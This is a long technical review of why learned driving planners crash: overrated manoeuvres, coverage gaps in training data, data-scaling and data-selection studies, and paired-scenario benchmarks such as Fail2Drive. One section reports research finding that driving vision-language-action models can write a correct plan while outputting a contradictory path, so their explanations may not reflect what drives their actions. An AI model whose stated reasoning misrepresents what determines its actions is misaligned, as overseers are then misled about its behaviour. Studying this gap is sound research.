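The curse is harmless if the options are equally good. It shrinks as their true values move apart, though more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their 2006 paper, consider three options whose true values are one s apart. The planner picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54s; the original paper gave 0.22s.

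A collision becomes likely when the model is accurate for the safe manoeuvre and inaccurate for many dangerous ones. Suppose braking has a true value of 0, which the model estimates exactly, and ten different swerves each have a true value of −1, which the model estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Each swerve has a 16% chance of looking better than braking. The planner swerves if at least one does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. With 100 swerves, it would almost always make the wrong choice. If the standard deviation fell to 0.25, the chance with ten swerves would be about 0.03%.

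Improving the model therefore helps, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that it can't remove the problem entirely. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The theorem doesn't establish how serious these ranking errors are or whether a planner would run into them. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while still ruling out a relaxed form of exploitation, which favours short horizons.

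### SAFER: when the search leaves the training data

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply this reasoning to driving. Let J(a) be the value that the world model predicts for a manoeuvre a, and J*(a) its true expected value. The model error is e(a) = J(a) − J*(a). Write â for the manoeuvre the planner chooses and a* for the one that is truly best. The regret, J*(a*) − J*(â), is the value lost by choosing wrongly. Two results follow:

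- **Bias:** if the candidates are fixed in advance and the model is right on average about each of them, the average of e(â) is at least as large as the average regret, which is never negative.
- **Regret:** in every single decision, the regret is at most e(â) − e(a*).

The planner chose â, so J(â) ≥ J(a*). Substituting J* + e for J on both sides and rearranging gives the limit on regret, and averaging gives the bias. In the swerving example, if the model overrates one swerve by 1.5, that swerve has a predicted value of 0.5 and the planner chooses it over braking. The regret is 1, which is within the limit of 1.5.

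The limit involves only two manoeuvres, the chosen one and the best one. Recordings of competent driving may cover the best one well, but they contain few examples of braking too late or pulling out too early. The model's errors on such manoeuvres are therefore large, and the search tends to choose those that the model overrates most. So even in a familiar situation, such as a slower car ahead, the search may consider a manoeuvre that the recordings rarely show.

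SAFER adds those actions to the training data by staging failures in the CARLA simulator. An expert policy, 13 partly trained policies and scripted mistakes such as late braking produced 22 million steps of driving, about 610 hours, with 30,566 collisions. The expert policy labelled every step with the action it would have taken. A world model trained on this data predicts the next 1.6 seconds. Ten times a second, the planner scores 270 candidate action sequences by their predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted collision risk. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the best sequences. Using this planner, the system drives for another million steps and updates parts of its model from the results.

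The risk predictor was also vulnerable to causal confusion. Hard braking and danger occur together in driving data, so the predictor could learn that braking leads to collisions. Qu and colleagues therefore penalised the predictor in training whenever harder braking raised its predicted risk.

Each successive version drove 76 routes three times. The input was an exact overhead view from the simulator, which largely rules out perception errors.

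| Version | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Routes completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no search | 27.9 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Search with the world model | 31.7 | 20.6 | 38% |
| Search with the risk penalty | 28.3 | 12.7 | 50% |
| After updating its predictions of motion, reward and risk from its own driving | 20.6 | 8.8 | 57% |
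| After retraining with extra pedestrian data | 16.0 | 5.5 | 62% |

Search on its own didn't make the car safer, and the rate of running red lights rose from 1.3 to 5.7 per 100 km. These results would be expected if the planner were choosing overrated manoeuvres, although the comparison doesn't measure overrating directly. Training the system on experience of its own choices then reduced collisions, but the overall driving score did not rise in the two towns that supplied no training data. The extra pedestrian data came with a larger data set and complete retraining, so its effect is harder to isolate.

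The final system's crashes are more direct evidence. On recorded collisions from the training data, the original risk predictor estimated a crash probability above 50% during the last second in at least 95% of cases. The final system had 68 collisions while moving, and in the last 1.6 seconds the predicted risk of its chosen plan exceeded 50% in only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian collisions. A planner that rejects plans with a high predicted risk will crash mostly on plans whose risk it underestimates. Some of these crashes may also have followed moves by other road users that no model could have predicted.

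Here a coverage gap causes the reasoning error. Choosing the action with the highest score is sound if the scores are accurate, but they become inaccurate where there is little data on an action's consequences. More data on those actions would prevent some of the collisions, and so might a planner that gave less weight to estimates based on little data. The method also seems to matter when the data are the same. DreamerV3, another learning method that Qu and colleagues trained on the same recordings, hit pedestrians 1.1 times per 100 km, compared with 5.5 for SAFER, and had a similar rate of vehicle collisions. On a second benchmark, where another car deliberately cuts in, SAFER crashed in 31% of scenarios and the best competing method in 25%.

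A planner can also fail because it never tries the right manoeuvre. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this fault from bad scoring in simulated robot tasks by giving the planner's own scoring function a solution known to work. If the known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault. In one block-pushing task, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. In another set of tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates, because the model's predictions were poor. A search four times larger improved actual outcomes only where the search had been at fault. The same test should work for a car if a careful driver's manoeuvre is used as the known solution.

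### Hazards that are probably not there

A decision can go wrong even with an accurate model and a complete search, if the planner acts on the most likely state of the world and ignores the others. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 50 km/h. At such vans, in this invented example, there is a 1% chance that somebody is about to step out. The sensors would detect 60% of these people, over the bonnet or under the chassis, and they have detected nobody. The remaining probability is

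0.01 × 0.4 / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99) = 0.4%

If a person does step out, the car will be 15 metres away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and would hit the person at about 32 km/h. From 30 km/h it needs only 9 metres. Count the collision as 1,000 units of harm and the delay from slowing down as 1 unit:

| Action | Harm if nobody steps out (99.6%) | Harm if somebody does (0.4%) | Expected harm |
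|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50 km/h | 0 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Slow to 30 km/h | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most likely state is an empty space behind the van. A planner that assumes this state will keep its speed, since slowing down carries a penalty of 1 unit and has no benefit if nobody is there. The assumption will be right about 249 times in 250, and the car will hit somebody the other time. A planner that minimises expected harm will slow down every time, as long as the probability that somebody is there is above one in 1,000.

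Whether the fault lies in coverage depends on why the system did not act on the 0.4% probability. If the training data contained few people emerging from behind vans, the system may estimate the probability as close to zero, which is a coverage gap. If the system estimates it correctly but the planner discards the estimate, this is a reasoning error. If the true probability is instead one in 100,000, staying at 50 km/h is the better choice under these weights, so a collision can follow a decision that contained no error. SAFER's risk penalty resembles the expected-harm rule because even an improbable collision lowers a plan's score.

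*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls a related type of hazard "dormant": a visible road user who doesn't affect the car now but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian standing beside a crosswalk. When a van hides the pedestrian, the driving system must also infer from the van that someone may be behind it.

### A correct plan and a different path

The architecture of a vision-language-action model allows it to write that it will stop for a pedestrian and then output a path that continues at full speed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA, takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. A language model generates the reasoning and then a coded version of the path, which a separate decoder turns into a smooth trajectory. Each stage can draw on everything before it, so the path depends on the reasoning and also directly on the images and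 recent motion. If recent motion alone predicts the recorded path well, training does little to make the decoder use the text, and the model can learn the copying shortcut even though it writes an explanation.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) includes ORION, a model in which the link between written reasoning and action can be even looser. Its planner receives a list of numbers from inside the language model instead of the written text, so the reasoning and the planned action can differ without any contradiction in the computation. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to reward consistency between reasoning and action in Alpamayo-R1, which suggests that ordinary training had not produced enough of it.

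*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) goes further and proposes that the written reasoning is a by-product of training that does not affect planning. If so, an explanation written before a crash, whether sensible or foolish, would not show whether the system had made a reasoning error. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* raises the same concern that explanations can be coherent but have no causal link to the action.

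### Observations that tell the mechanisms apart

Most of the tests below require control over the system's inputs or access to its internal scores, which outside investigators of a road crash seldom have. A gap in data on particular actions is part of what causes a manoeuvre to be overrated, so the contrast in that case is with a model that lacks data on the whole situation.

| Mechanism | Observation that points to it | What a plain coverage gap would show |
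|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Changing only the suspected cue, such as the dashboard light, changes the action while the hazard stays the same. Retraining on the same recordings without the cue improves driving. | Removing the cue makes little difference, but more recordings of the hazard help. |
| Copying the previous action | In the same scene, the action follows whatever recent motion the experimenter supplies. Errors cluster where the driver changed action. | Errors persist throughout the unfamiliar situation, whatever the recent motion. |
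| Overrated manoeuvre | Predictions are accurate for the manoeuvres in the recordings and too favourable for the chosen one. The model scores a known safe manoeuvre below it. | Predictions are poor for every manoeuvre in that situation. |
| Acting on the most likely state | The system's estimate of a hidden pedestrian is about right, but its speed doesn't respond to it. | The estimate itself is far too low, and examples of people emerging correct it. |
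| Break between plan and action | The written plan is correct and the path contradicts it. Reversing the meaning of the text barely moves the path. | The written plan also misses or misjudges the hazard. |

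## Experiments that change the training data

Several research groups have tested for coverage gaps directly by changing the training data and measuring the effect on driving, mostly in simulation. These experiments also test the view that more and better-chosen data is the main solution to rare failures. If that view is right, collisions should keep falling as data sets grow, adding rare scenes should help more than adding ordinary ones, and changing the learning method on the same data should matter much less.

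### How failures fall as training grows

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers to train 84 networks of different sizes. Each network takes in the last five seconds of traffic and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the movements that actually followed. On recordings held back from training, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation fitted the curve

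loss = a × compute^(−b) + constant

This is a power law plus a constant. Every tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the loss above the constant.

The team then fine-tuned the networks to follow a route and let them drive in simulated scenarios lasting 30 seconds. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computation increased, the number of failures also fell along a power law plus a constant. But the computation spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with seven for the comparable result in language models. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that establishing a power law for their open-loop distance measures would take a study over many more orders of magnitude. That caution should also apply to the closed-loop curve, which comes from the same series of networks.

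The study doesn't isolate the effect of data, because it used the extra computation for larger networks as well as more examples. At the best balance between the two, a tenfold increase in computation means about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many training examples. A larger network may reason better even when trained on the same recordings, so the drop in failures could reflect fewer coverage gaps, fewer reasoning errors or both.

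One finding may reflect coverage gaps. For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it could train on more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving networks need the extra data to capture less common kinds of driving, but they did not test this. They also leave open what the constant in the loss curve represents. It could be the real unpredictability of traffic, the limited size of the data set, or information that the perception system never passes on. More recordings with the same inputs would not supply that missing information.

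Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, come closer to testing the effect of data alone. They trained six models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million camera frames, keeping each model's design the same. Two of the models are versions of TransFuser, an established driving network. The other four are vision-language-action models, two of which also learn to predict future camera images.

| Model | Change in collision rate, 70,000 to 700,000 frames | Change, 700,000 to 70 million frames | Overall change |
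|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | −37% | −16% | −47% |
| TransFuser, 7 billion parameters | −15% | −24% | −36% |
| Model with discrete image codes | −42% | −14% | −50% |
| The same, with image prediction | −46% | −25% | −59% |
| Model with continuous image features | −51% | −22% | −62% |
| The same, with image prediction | −38% | −41% | −64% |

By the definition used here, coverage gaps were among the causes of the collisions that disappeared. But a thousand times more data removed only between a third and two-thirds of the collisions, even though the researchers had enriched the largest set with dangerous events. In four of the six models, the last hundredfold increase in data reduced collisions less than the first tenfold increase. Either a heavy tail of rare situations or reasoning errors that data cannot remove would produce this pattern. The test set had only 100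 challenging scenarios, so the individual percentages are rough.

### Rare clips compared with random clips

If collisions come from poor coverage of rare situations, training on a few well-chosen clips should help more than training on many ordinary ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenLongTail* on Alpamayo R1, the NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before producing a path. Many recordings of rare events come from a single dashboard camera, but Alpamayo R1 takes four camera views. OpenLongTail estimates the car's motion from the front video, generates the side views with a video model, and crops the front view to make the fourth.

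The researchers fine-tuned the model on several mixtures of clips and ran it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D, so it can render what the cameras would see when the car leaves the recorded path. The paper describes 53 long-tail events with two runs each.

| Fine-tuning data | Collision rate at complex intersections | Collision rate overall | Average driving score |
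|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 random clips | 25.0% | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Random clips and NVIDIA long-tail clips, real side views | 0% | 0% | 0.764 |
| Random clips and NVIDIA long-tail clips, synthetic side views | 0% | 0% | 0.748 |
| As above with Waymo long-tail clips, real side views | 12.5% | 5.6% | 0.736 |
| As above with Waymo long-tail clips, synthetic side views | 12.5% | 5.6% | 0.748 |

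The initial rate of 58.8% is a poor measure of how much the model lacked knowledge of rare events, because random clips alone brought it down to 11.1%, about four-fifths of the fall to 0%. A random sample of 10,000 clips probably includes some unusual scenes, but nobody selected it for them. Fine-tuning may also have helped the model adjust to the test's camera set-up or driving style. Liu and colleagues describe the random clips as a baseline for adaptation to ordinary data.

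The remaining difference is based on very few collisions. The percentages cannot come from 53 events or 106 runs. They fit 18 test cases: eight complex intersections, two events with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two work zones. (The untuned model's figures fit 17, with one intersection missing.) The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If there were 18 cases, the model collided in two after training on random clips and in none after the long-tail clips were added. If the two mixtures were equally good, two collisions would both occur with the same mixture by chance about half the time. A result of 0 in 18 is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

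The driving score is somewhat better evidence that long-tail clips help. At complex intersections, it rose from 0.659 with random clips to about 0.745 with either kind of long-tail clip added. But no model was trained with an equal number of extra random clips instead, so part of this gain may come from having more data.

Adding long-tail clips from Waymo then lowered the score on complex intersections to about 0.695, and one of the eight cases apparently ended in a collision again. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two data sources. The NVIDIA clips included 671 examples in which cones, closures or temporary markings override the normal lanes, and 62 in which a worker or police officer directs traffic. The Waymo clips included 52 examples of the first kind and none of the second. Most intersections in the Waymo clips had a regular layout, so adding these clips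 reduced the share of unusual layouts in the training data.

If this explanation is right, a model can get worse at following a worker who waves cars through a red light even when its training data keeps every example of this, because performance depends on the proportion of such examples as well as their number. Retraining on the same clips with more weight on the 62 examples would test this. Without that test, the explanation is plausible but rests on a small set of intersections.

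### Choosing what to add

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, make the best case for choosing data carefully. Their method, MOSAIC, divides a pool of clips into groups, for example by city. Small trial runs show how much the planner improves when it trains on extra clips from one group, and the method fits a curve to each:

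expected gain from n clips = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the most the group can contribute, and τ is the number of clips needed to reach about 63% of that. MOSAIC adds clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain for the next clip. With four cities as the groups, it began with Boston and Singapore, whose clips helped quickly but soon added little. After about 500 clips it turned mainly to Pittsburgh. It started adding clips from Las Vegas as well only after about 2,500, when the expected gains from the other three cities had shrunk.

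The metric was the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, which runs from 0 to 100. It multiplies a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort by four penalties, including one for collisions the car causes and one for leaving the drivable area. A serious violation can therefore reduce a scene's score to zero.

A planner trained on 1,000 clips scored 72.0. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 clips chosen by MOSAIC raised it to 84.3. On a smaller, curated data set, 2,400 chosen clips did as well as the whole pool of 4,141. Choosing clips therefore reduced the amount of data needed, but the benefit for collisions was smaller. The no-collision part of the score rose from 94.1 to 96.3 with random clips and to 97.0 with MOSAIC, so random clips achieved more than three-quarters of MOSAIC's gain. Choosing the clips on which the planner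 was least certain gave an overall score of only 73.5, well below random choice.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, value each example by its effect on a particular planner. They worked with 208,413 synthetic examples, in which automated planners stand in for expert drivers. The method has four steps:

1. Train the planner on real recordings and score its driving in 4,000 other real scenes.
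2. For each synthetic example, estimate how a little extra training on it would change the planner's imitation error in each of those scenes. The estimate uses gradients, so it needs no retraining.
3. Add up the estimated improvements, weighting each scene by how far the planner's score there was above or below average.
4. Keep the examples with the highest totals, such as the top quarter, and retrain the planner on them together with all the real data.

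The third step gives negative weights to scenes where the planner did badly, so an example that would improve its imitation there loses value. PAD therefore favours examples that reinforce what the planner already does well, rather than examples that fill gaps. Its success is thus weak evidence that missing situations were the problem.

DiffusionDrive, one of three planners in the study, scored 84.8 overall on the standard test with real data alone, 85.5 with the whole synthetic pool, 85.7 with a random quarter of it and 88.3 with PAD's top quarter. Most of PAD's gain over real data alone came from better progress along the route, while the no-collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. In the second stage of a harder test, synthetic data did reduce collisions, raising the no-collision score from 80.5 with real data to 84.2 with the whole pool, but selecting the data with PAD brought no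 further reduction, with a score of 83.3.

Training on the whole pool also caused new failures. Compared with training on real data alone, it lowered DiffusionDrive's score in 32% of the standard test scenes, while training on PAD's quarter of the pool lowered it in 12%. For another planner, MeanFuser, the figures were 51% and 13%. In one scene, an intersection with cross traffic, DiffusionDrive scored 50 after training on real data alone, zero with the whole pool and 86 with PAD's quarter. Each training run used a single random seed, so chance may explain some of these changes.

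To find out whether certain examples were responsible, Xu and colleagues sorted the pool into fifths by estimated value and retrained DiffusionDrive five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. The model's score rose by 0.7 points without the lowest fifth and by 1.4 without the next lowest. It fell by 1.3 points without the highest fifth, mostly because comfort got worse. Some examples therefore do more harm than good. Xu and colleagues mention redundant examples, errors in the demonstrated paths and a mismatch with the planner's objective as general reasons, but they don't trace any particular failure to particular examples.

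A simple coverage gap cannot explain these new failures, because every version of the planner trained on all the real recordings, including the examples that had once been enough to handle the intersection. The synthetic examples must have outweighed or contradicted those real examples.

Some failures also remained after PAD's selection. DiffusionDrive still came too close to a collision in one scene, a second planner broke traffic rules at a complex intersection, and MeanFuser left the road near an irregular junction. The researchers attribute these cases to unresolved complexity in the planner or the scene. Nobody tried adding examples of those junctions, so coverage gaps may still be the cause.

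The most valuable examples also differed among the three planners. The top quarters for any two planners had about 15% of their combined examples in common, compared with about 14% for two quarters picked at random. Noise in the estimates could explain part of this difference between planners. The rest means that a data set has no fixed list of gaps, because an example that helps one planner may be useless to another.

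### Rare cases and hard cases

Researchers who search for rare data assume that rare situations are the ones a system gets wrong. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption for walking rather than driving. They trained a vision-language-action model on videos that pedestrians filmed in 30 cities, and had it predict the pedestrian's path over the next five seconds.

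A case counted as rare if its rarity score, based on unusual combinations of objects, their positions and the pedestrian's movement, was in the top 5%. A case counted as hard if the model's predicted path was among the worst 3%, either on average or at its end point. About 4.9% of cases were hard by this definition.

Only 24% of the hard cases were rare, and only 14% of the rare cases were hard. These percentages don't quite agree with the definitions, since they imply that about 8% of all cases were rare, not 5%. With either figure, rare cases were roughly three to five times as common among the hard cases as chance would produce, so rarity does make errors more likely.

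The result depends on how rarity is measured. The score adds up the rarity of every feature in a scene and divides by the square root of the number of features. If one scene has four times as many features as another and they are equally unusual on average, its score is twice as high, so crowded streets tend to count as rare. The "hard" label is also flawed, because it reflects prediction errors rather than collisions. A pedestrian may pass an obstacle on either side, and the error is large if the model predicts the wrong one.

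Xia and colleagues then identified a fixed set of hard test cases and tested whether fine-tuning the model on more examples would resolve them.

| Additional training data | Average error on all test cases | Average error on hard test cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 m | 0.286 m |
| Random examples | 0.091 m | 0.277 m |
| Hard examples | 0.121 m | 0.230 m |
| Hard and random examples | 0.093 m | 0.217 m |

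Training on hard examples reduced the error on hard cases by about a fifth but made the model worse overall. Mixing in random examples prevented nearly all of the overall decline and reduced the hard-case error by about a quarter. Cases selected for large errors tend to improve somewhat regardless of training, because some of those errors were due to chance. The small gain from random examples suggests this effect was minor.

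Training on hard examples helped even though most of them were common situations. A frequent situation can therefore still be a coverage gap, and counting how often situations occur will miss such gaps. But training on difficult examples does not reliably help, since the most uncertain clips performed poorly in the trials by Dimlioglu and colleagues. They measured difficulty by the planner's uncertainty, while Xia and colleagues measured it by actual error.

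### The same data with a different method

Whether data is the main answer also depends on how much a better method achieves with the data already collected. Li and colleagues attached three different path-generating components to the same pretrained model and trained all three on the 70 million frames. The best component, which generates the path one piece at a time, as a language model generates text, had a collision rate 35% below the worst. By comparison, increasing the data from 700,000 to 70 million frames had cut collisions by 14% to 41%, depending on the model. On a much smaller public data set, the same component had the lowest driving score of the three, so the best method depends on the amount of data.

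Missing recordings alone cannot explain the collisions that disappeared with the better component, because the recordings were the same. These collisions count as reasoning errors in a broad sense, though more data might also have prevented many of them.

For each trained network, Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the number of possible futures they sampled, from 8 to 1,024, and then grouped the samples into six predictions. More samples made the predictions more accurate, and up to a limit, a small network with many samples could match a larger one with few. The additional samples revealed futures that the network had already learned about. The test measured prediction accuracy, not collisions, but it shows that a system can fail to use something it has learned.

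The case for adding data is strongest when a system has little of it. In two designs tested by Li and colleagues, training the models to predict future images cut collisions by 3% and 12% at 70,000 frames, while using ten times as many frames without image prediction cut them by 42% and 51%. A further hundredfold increase, to 70 million frames, cut collisions by another 14% and 22%. Adding image prediction at that size had about as large an effect, cutting them by 20% and 16%.

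## Experiments that change the driving scenario

Researchers can also keep a trained system fixed and change the situation it drives through. If changing a single detail turns a safe drive into a collision, they know what triggered the failure.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Benchmarks in the CARLA simulator usually test models on the same types of scenario they trained on, so a model can do well by memorising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic settings. One uses standard CARLA material, while the other contains one deliberate change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes come from 17 new scenario classes, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on them.

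A failure on a changed route would mean little if the route could not be driven safely. To check this, the researchers extended a rule-based expert, which reads exact positions from the simulator, to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all of them can be driven safely. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a later system tested on the same routes, explains that collisions, traffic violations, blockages and timeouts all count as failures.

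Seven learned models drove every route three times.

| Model | Input | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| ORION | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
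| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The average success rate dropped from 63% to 48%, and the average relative fall was 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall even though the simulator gave it the true position of each object, so poor perception is unlikely to explain its failures. SimLingo's fall was almost as large, despite the general knowledge in the pretrained vision-language model it builds on.

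The models' driving scores fell by only about 9% on average. This score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route can therefore score 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores at most 50. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a follow-up to Fail2Drive, also warns that the driving score can favour an agent that forces its way through.

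Newer systems do better. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds runtime software to existing driving models. The software raised the AutoMoT model's success rate from 64% to 89%, averaged over ordinary and changed routes, although its developers had extended it to handle Fail2Drive's conditions.

### Which changes cause failures

Gerstenecker and colleagues divide the changes into four types. The table shows how much each type lowered the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate for the four models that drove the ordinary routes reliably.

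| Type of change | Example | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour required | Wait at a fully blocked road | −47% | −64% | −44% | −60% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle or layout to steer around | Construction site without cones | −27% | −32% | −31% | −44% |
| Unfamiliar appearance of something to brake for | Animal crossing the road | −6% | −9% | −8% | −6% |
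| Irrelevant object to ignore | Construction site in the opposite lane | +4% | −6% | −2% | −14% |

The models often braked correctly for things that were absent from their training data, so a coverage gap does not by itself cause a failure. But HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles.

The large falls in the first row call for some caution because the ordinary routes paired with blocked roads, walls and pedestrians walking in the lane contain no hazard. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a hazard as well as the effect of its being unfamiliar. The expert's score hardly fell on the changed routes, which suggests that a system with the right rules can manage the hazards, although the researchers had written rules for exactly these scenarios.

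### Signs of memorised shortcuts

CARLA's standard construction sites have a warning sign and a row of traffic cones. Removing the cones but leaving the sign reduced PlanT's score from 100 to 0, although PlanT still received the positions of the remaining objects. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. PlanT also made a large evasive manoeuvre when a mailbox stood on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand at a construction site, even though the mailbox did not block its path.

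These results suggest causal confusion. SimLingo and PlanT collided more often when an ordinary car took priority unexpectedly than when an emergency vehicle did, so they also seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles do this.

When an obstacle fully blocks the road, the car should stop and wait 60 seconds for it to disappear. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed. In another scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and in four of five cases the wall shows a photograph of a road. Scores for all four models fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo sometimes adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph.

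SimLingo also hit pedestrians in 87% of the cases where a group walked along its lane. The model slowed down, but not enough to avoid them. Its written output often described a car or cyclist that was not there, probably because its training text usually described following a vehicle.

Some recorded failures were less serious. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers partly covered the signs. It still recognised them but stopped too far from the line.

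### Two explanations for the same failure

Pairing the ordinary and changed scenarios on the same road, with the same traffic, means that a sharper bend or heavier traffic cannot explain why a collision occurs in only one of them. Repeated runs reduce the influence of chance. The deliberate change is then the likely cause of the difference in performance.

Changing the driving scenario can expose either a coverage gap or a reasoning error. In the construction example, PlanT had trained on sites with cones. Examples without cones might have taught it to change lanes at those sites too, in which case their absence from the training data was a coverage gap. PlanT also received the obstacle's position as input, and a correct inference from that position would have been enough to avoid the obstacle, so the failure may meet both definitions.

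To test for the coverage gap, researchers would have to add construction sites without cones to PlanT's training data, retrain it by the same method, and repeat the paired test. Fail2Drive's software can generate such scenes and record the expert driving through them, although a model trained on them would no longer be eligible for the benchmark. A second test with hay bales would be more informative. If the retrained model also avoided the bales, it would probably have learned to respond to blocked lanes in general. If it avoided only the construction sites, the extra data would have closed that coverage gap, but the model would still be relying on the shortcut.

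### Rare on the road but familiar in training

Some "long-tail" test scenarios are familiar to the models being tested. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) selected 11 such scenario types from Bench2Drive, including construction zones, accidents and jaywalking pedestrians. These are rare in ordinary traffic but standard in CARLA.

SteerVLA divides driving between two models. The first takes the camera image and produces a short reasoning trace and a detailed instruction, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly to the right. The second uses the image and the instruction to produce a path. Both models learned from the same recordings as SimLingo, the system Gao and colleagues compared SteerVLA with.

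| Bench2Drive routes | SimLingo driving score | SteerVLA driving score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 85.94 | 90.71 | +4.77 |
| 80 long-tail routes | 83.87 | 91.91 | +8.04 |
| Other 140, calculated from the rows above | 87.1 | 90.0 | +2.9 |

SteerVLA scored slightly higher on the long-tail routes than on the others, so scenarios that are rare on real roads were not especially hard for it. Nearly all of its advantage over SimLingo on these routes comes from three scenario types: construction zones (96.5 against 62.7), accidents (86.3 against 68.9) and blocked intersections (100 against 76.9). These three types cover only 25 routes, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

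SteerVLA scored higher than SimLingo using the same driving recordings, so the improvement came from the method and the text labels, not from additional recordings. Splitting the task between two models raised the overall score to 88.81, and more detailed labels raised it to 90.71. These gains don't establish that writing out the reasoning helped during driving. When *BLUE* switched SimLingo's text generation on and off, the text improved driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

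Some of SteerVLA's remaining failures begin when it changes lanes too early or too aggressively, which can leave it in an unusual position from which it fails to recover. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is a coverage gap in the training data, which consist mostly of expert driving and may contain too few states that follow a mistake. This explanation fits the theory of compounding errors, but they did not test it by retraining the system with recovery examples added. It also covers only the failed recovery, not the bad lane change that came before it.

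### Hard scenarios for a hand-written planner

If learned planners do worse in rare scenarios only because they lack training data, planners with hand-written rules should not show the same weakness. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic. PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of an earlier nuPlan competition, generates 15 candidate paths at each step and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. RAD extends PDM-Closed.

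| Driver | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios | Gap to human, ordinary | Gap to human, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from recordings | 94.00 | 85.96 | | |
| PDM-Closed | 93.20 | 75.19 | 0.80 | 10.77 |
| RAD | 92.31 | 80.53 | 1.69 | 5.43 |

PDM-Closed almost matched the human score in ordinary scenarios but fell well behind in hard ones. Selection explains part of this gap, because the hard set's creators chose scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly. However, the human score also fell by 8 points on the hard set, and the scores of five learned planners in the same study fell by 8 to 20 points.

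Ghosh and colleagues trace much of PDM-Closed's weakness to its design. The planner chooses the routes for its candidate paths at the start of a drive and never updates them, and it cannot change lanes. RAD searches for new routes at every step and can use neighbouring lanes, which helped to halve the gap to the human driver. PDM-Closed could not change lanes because its programmers had left the manoeuvre out, not because it lacked training examples. A low score in rare scenarios is therefore weak evidence of a coverage gap unless other evidence points to the training data.

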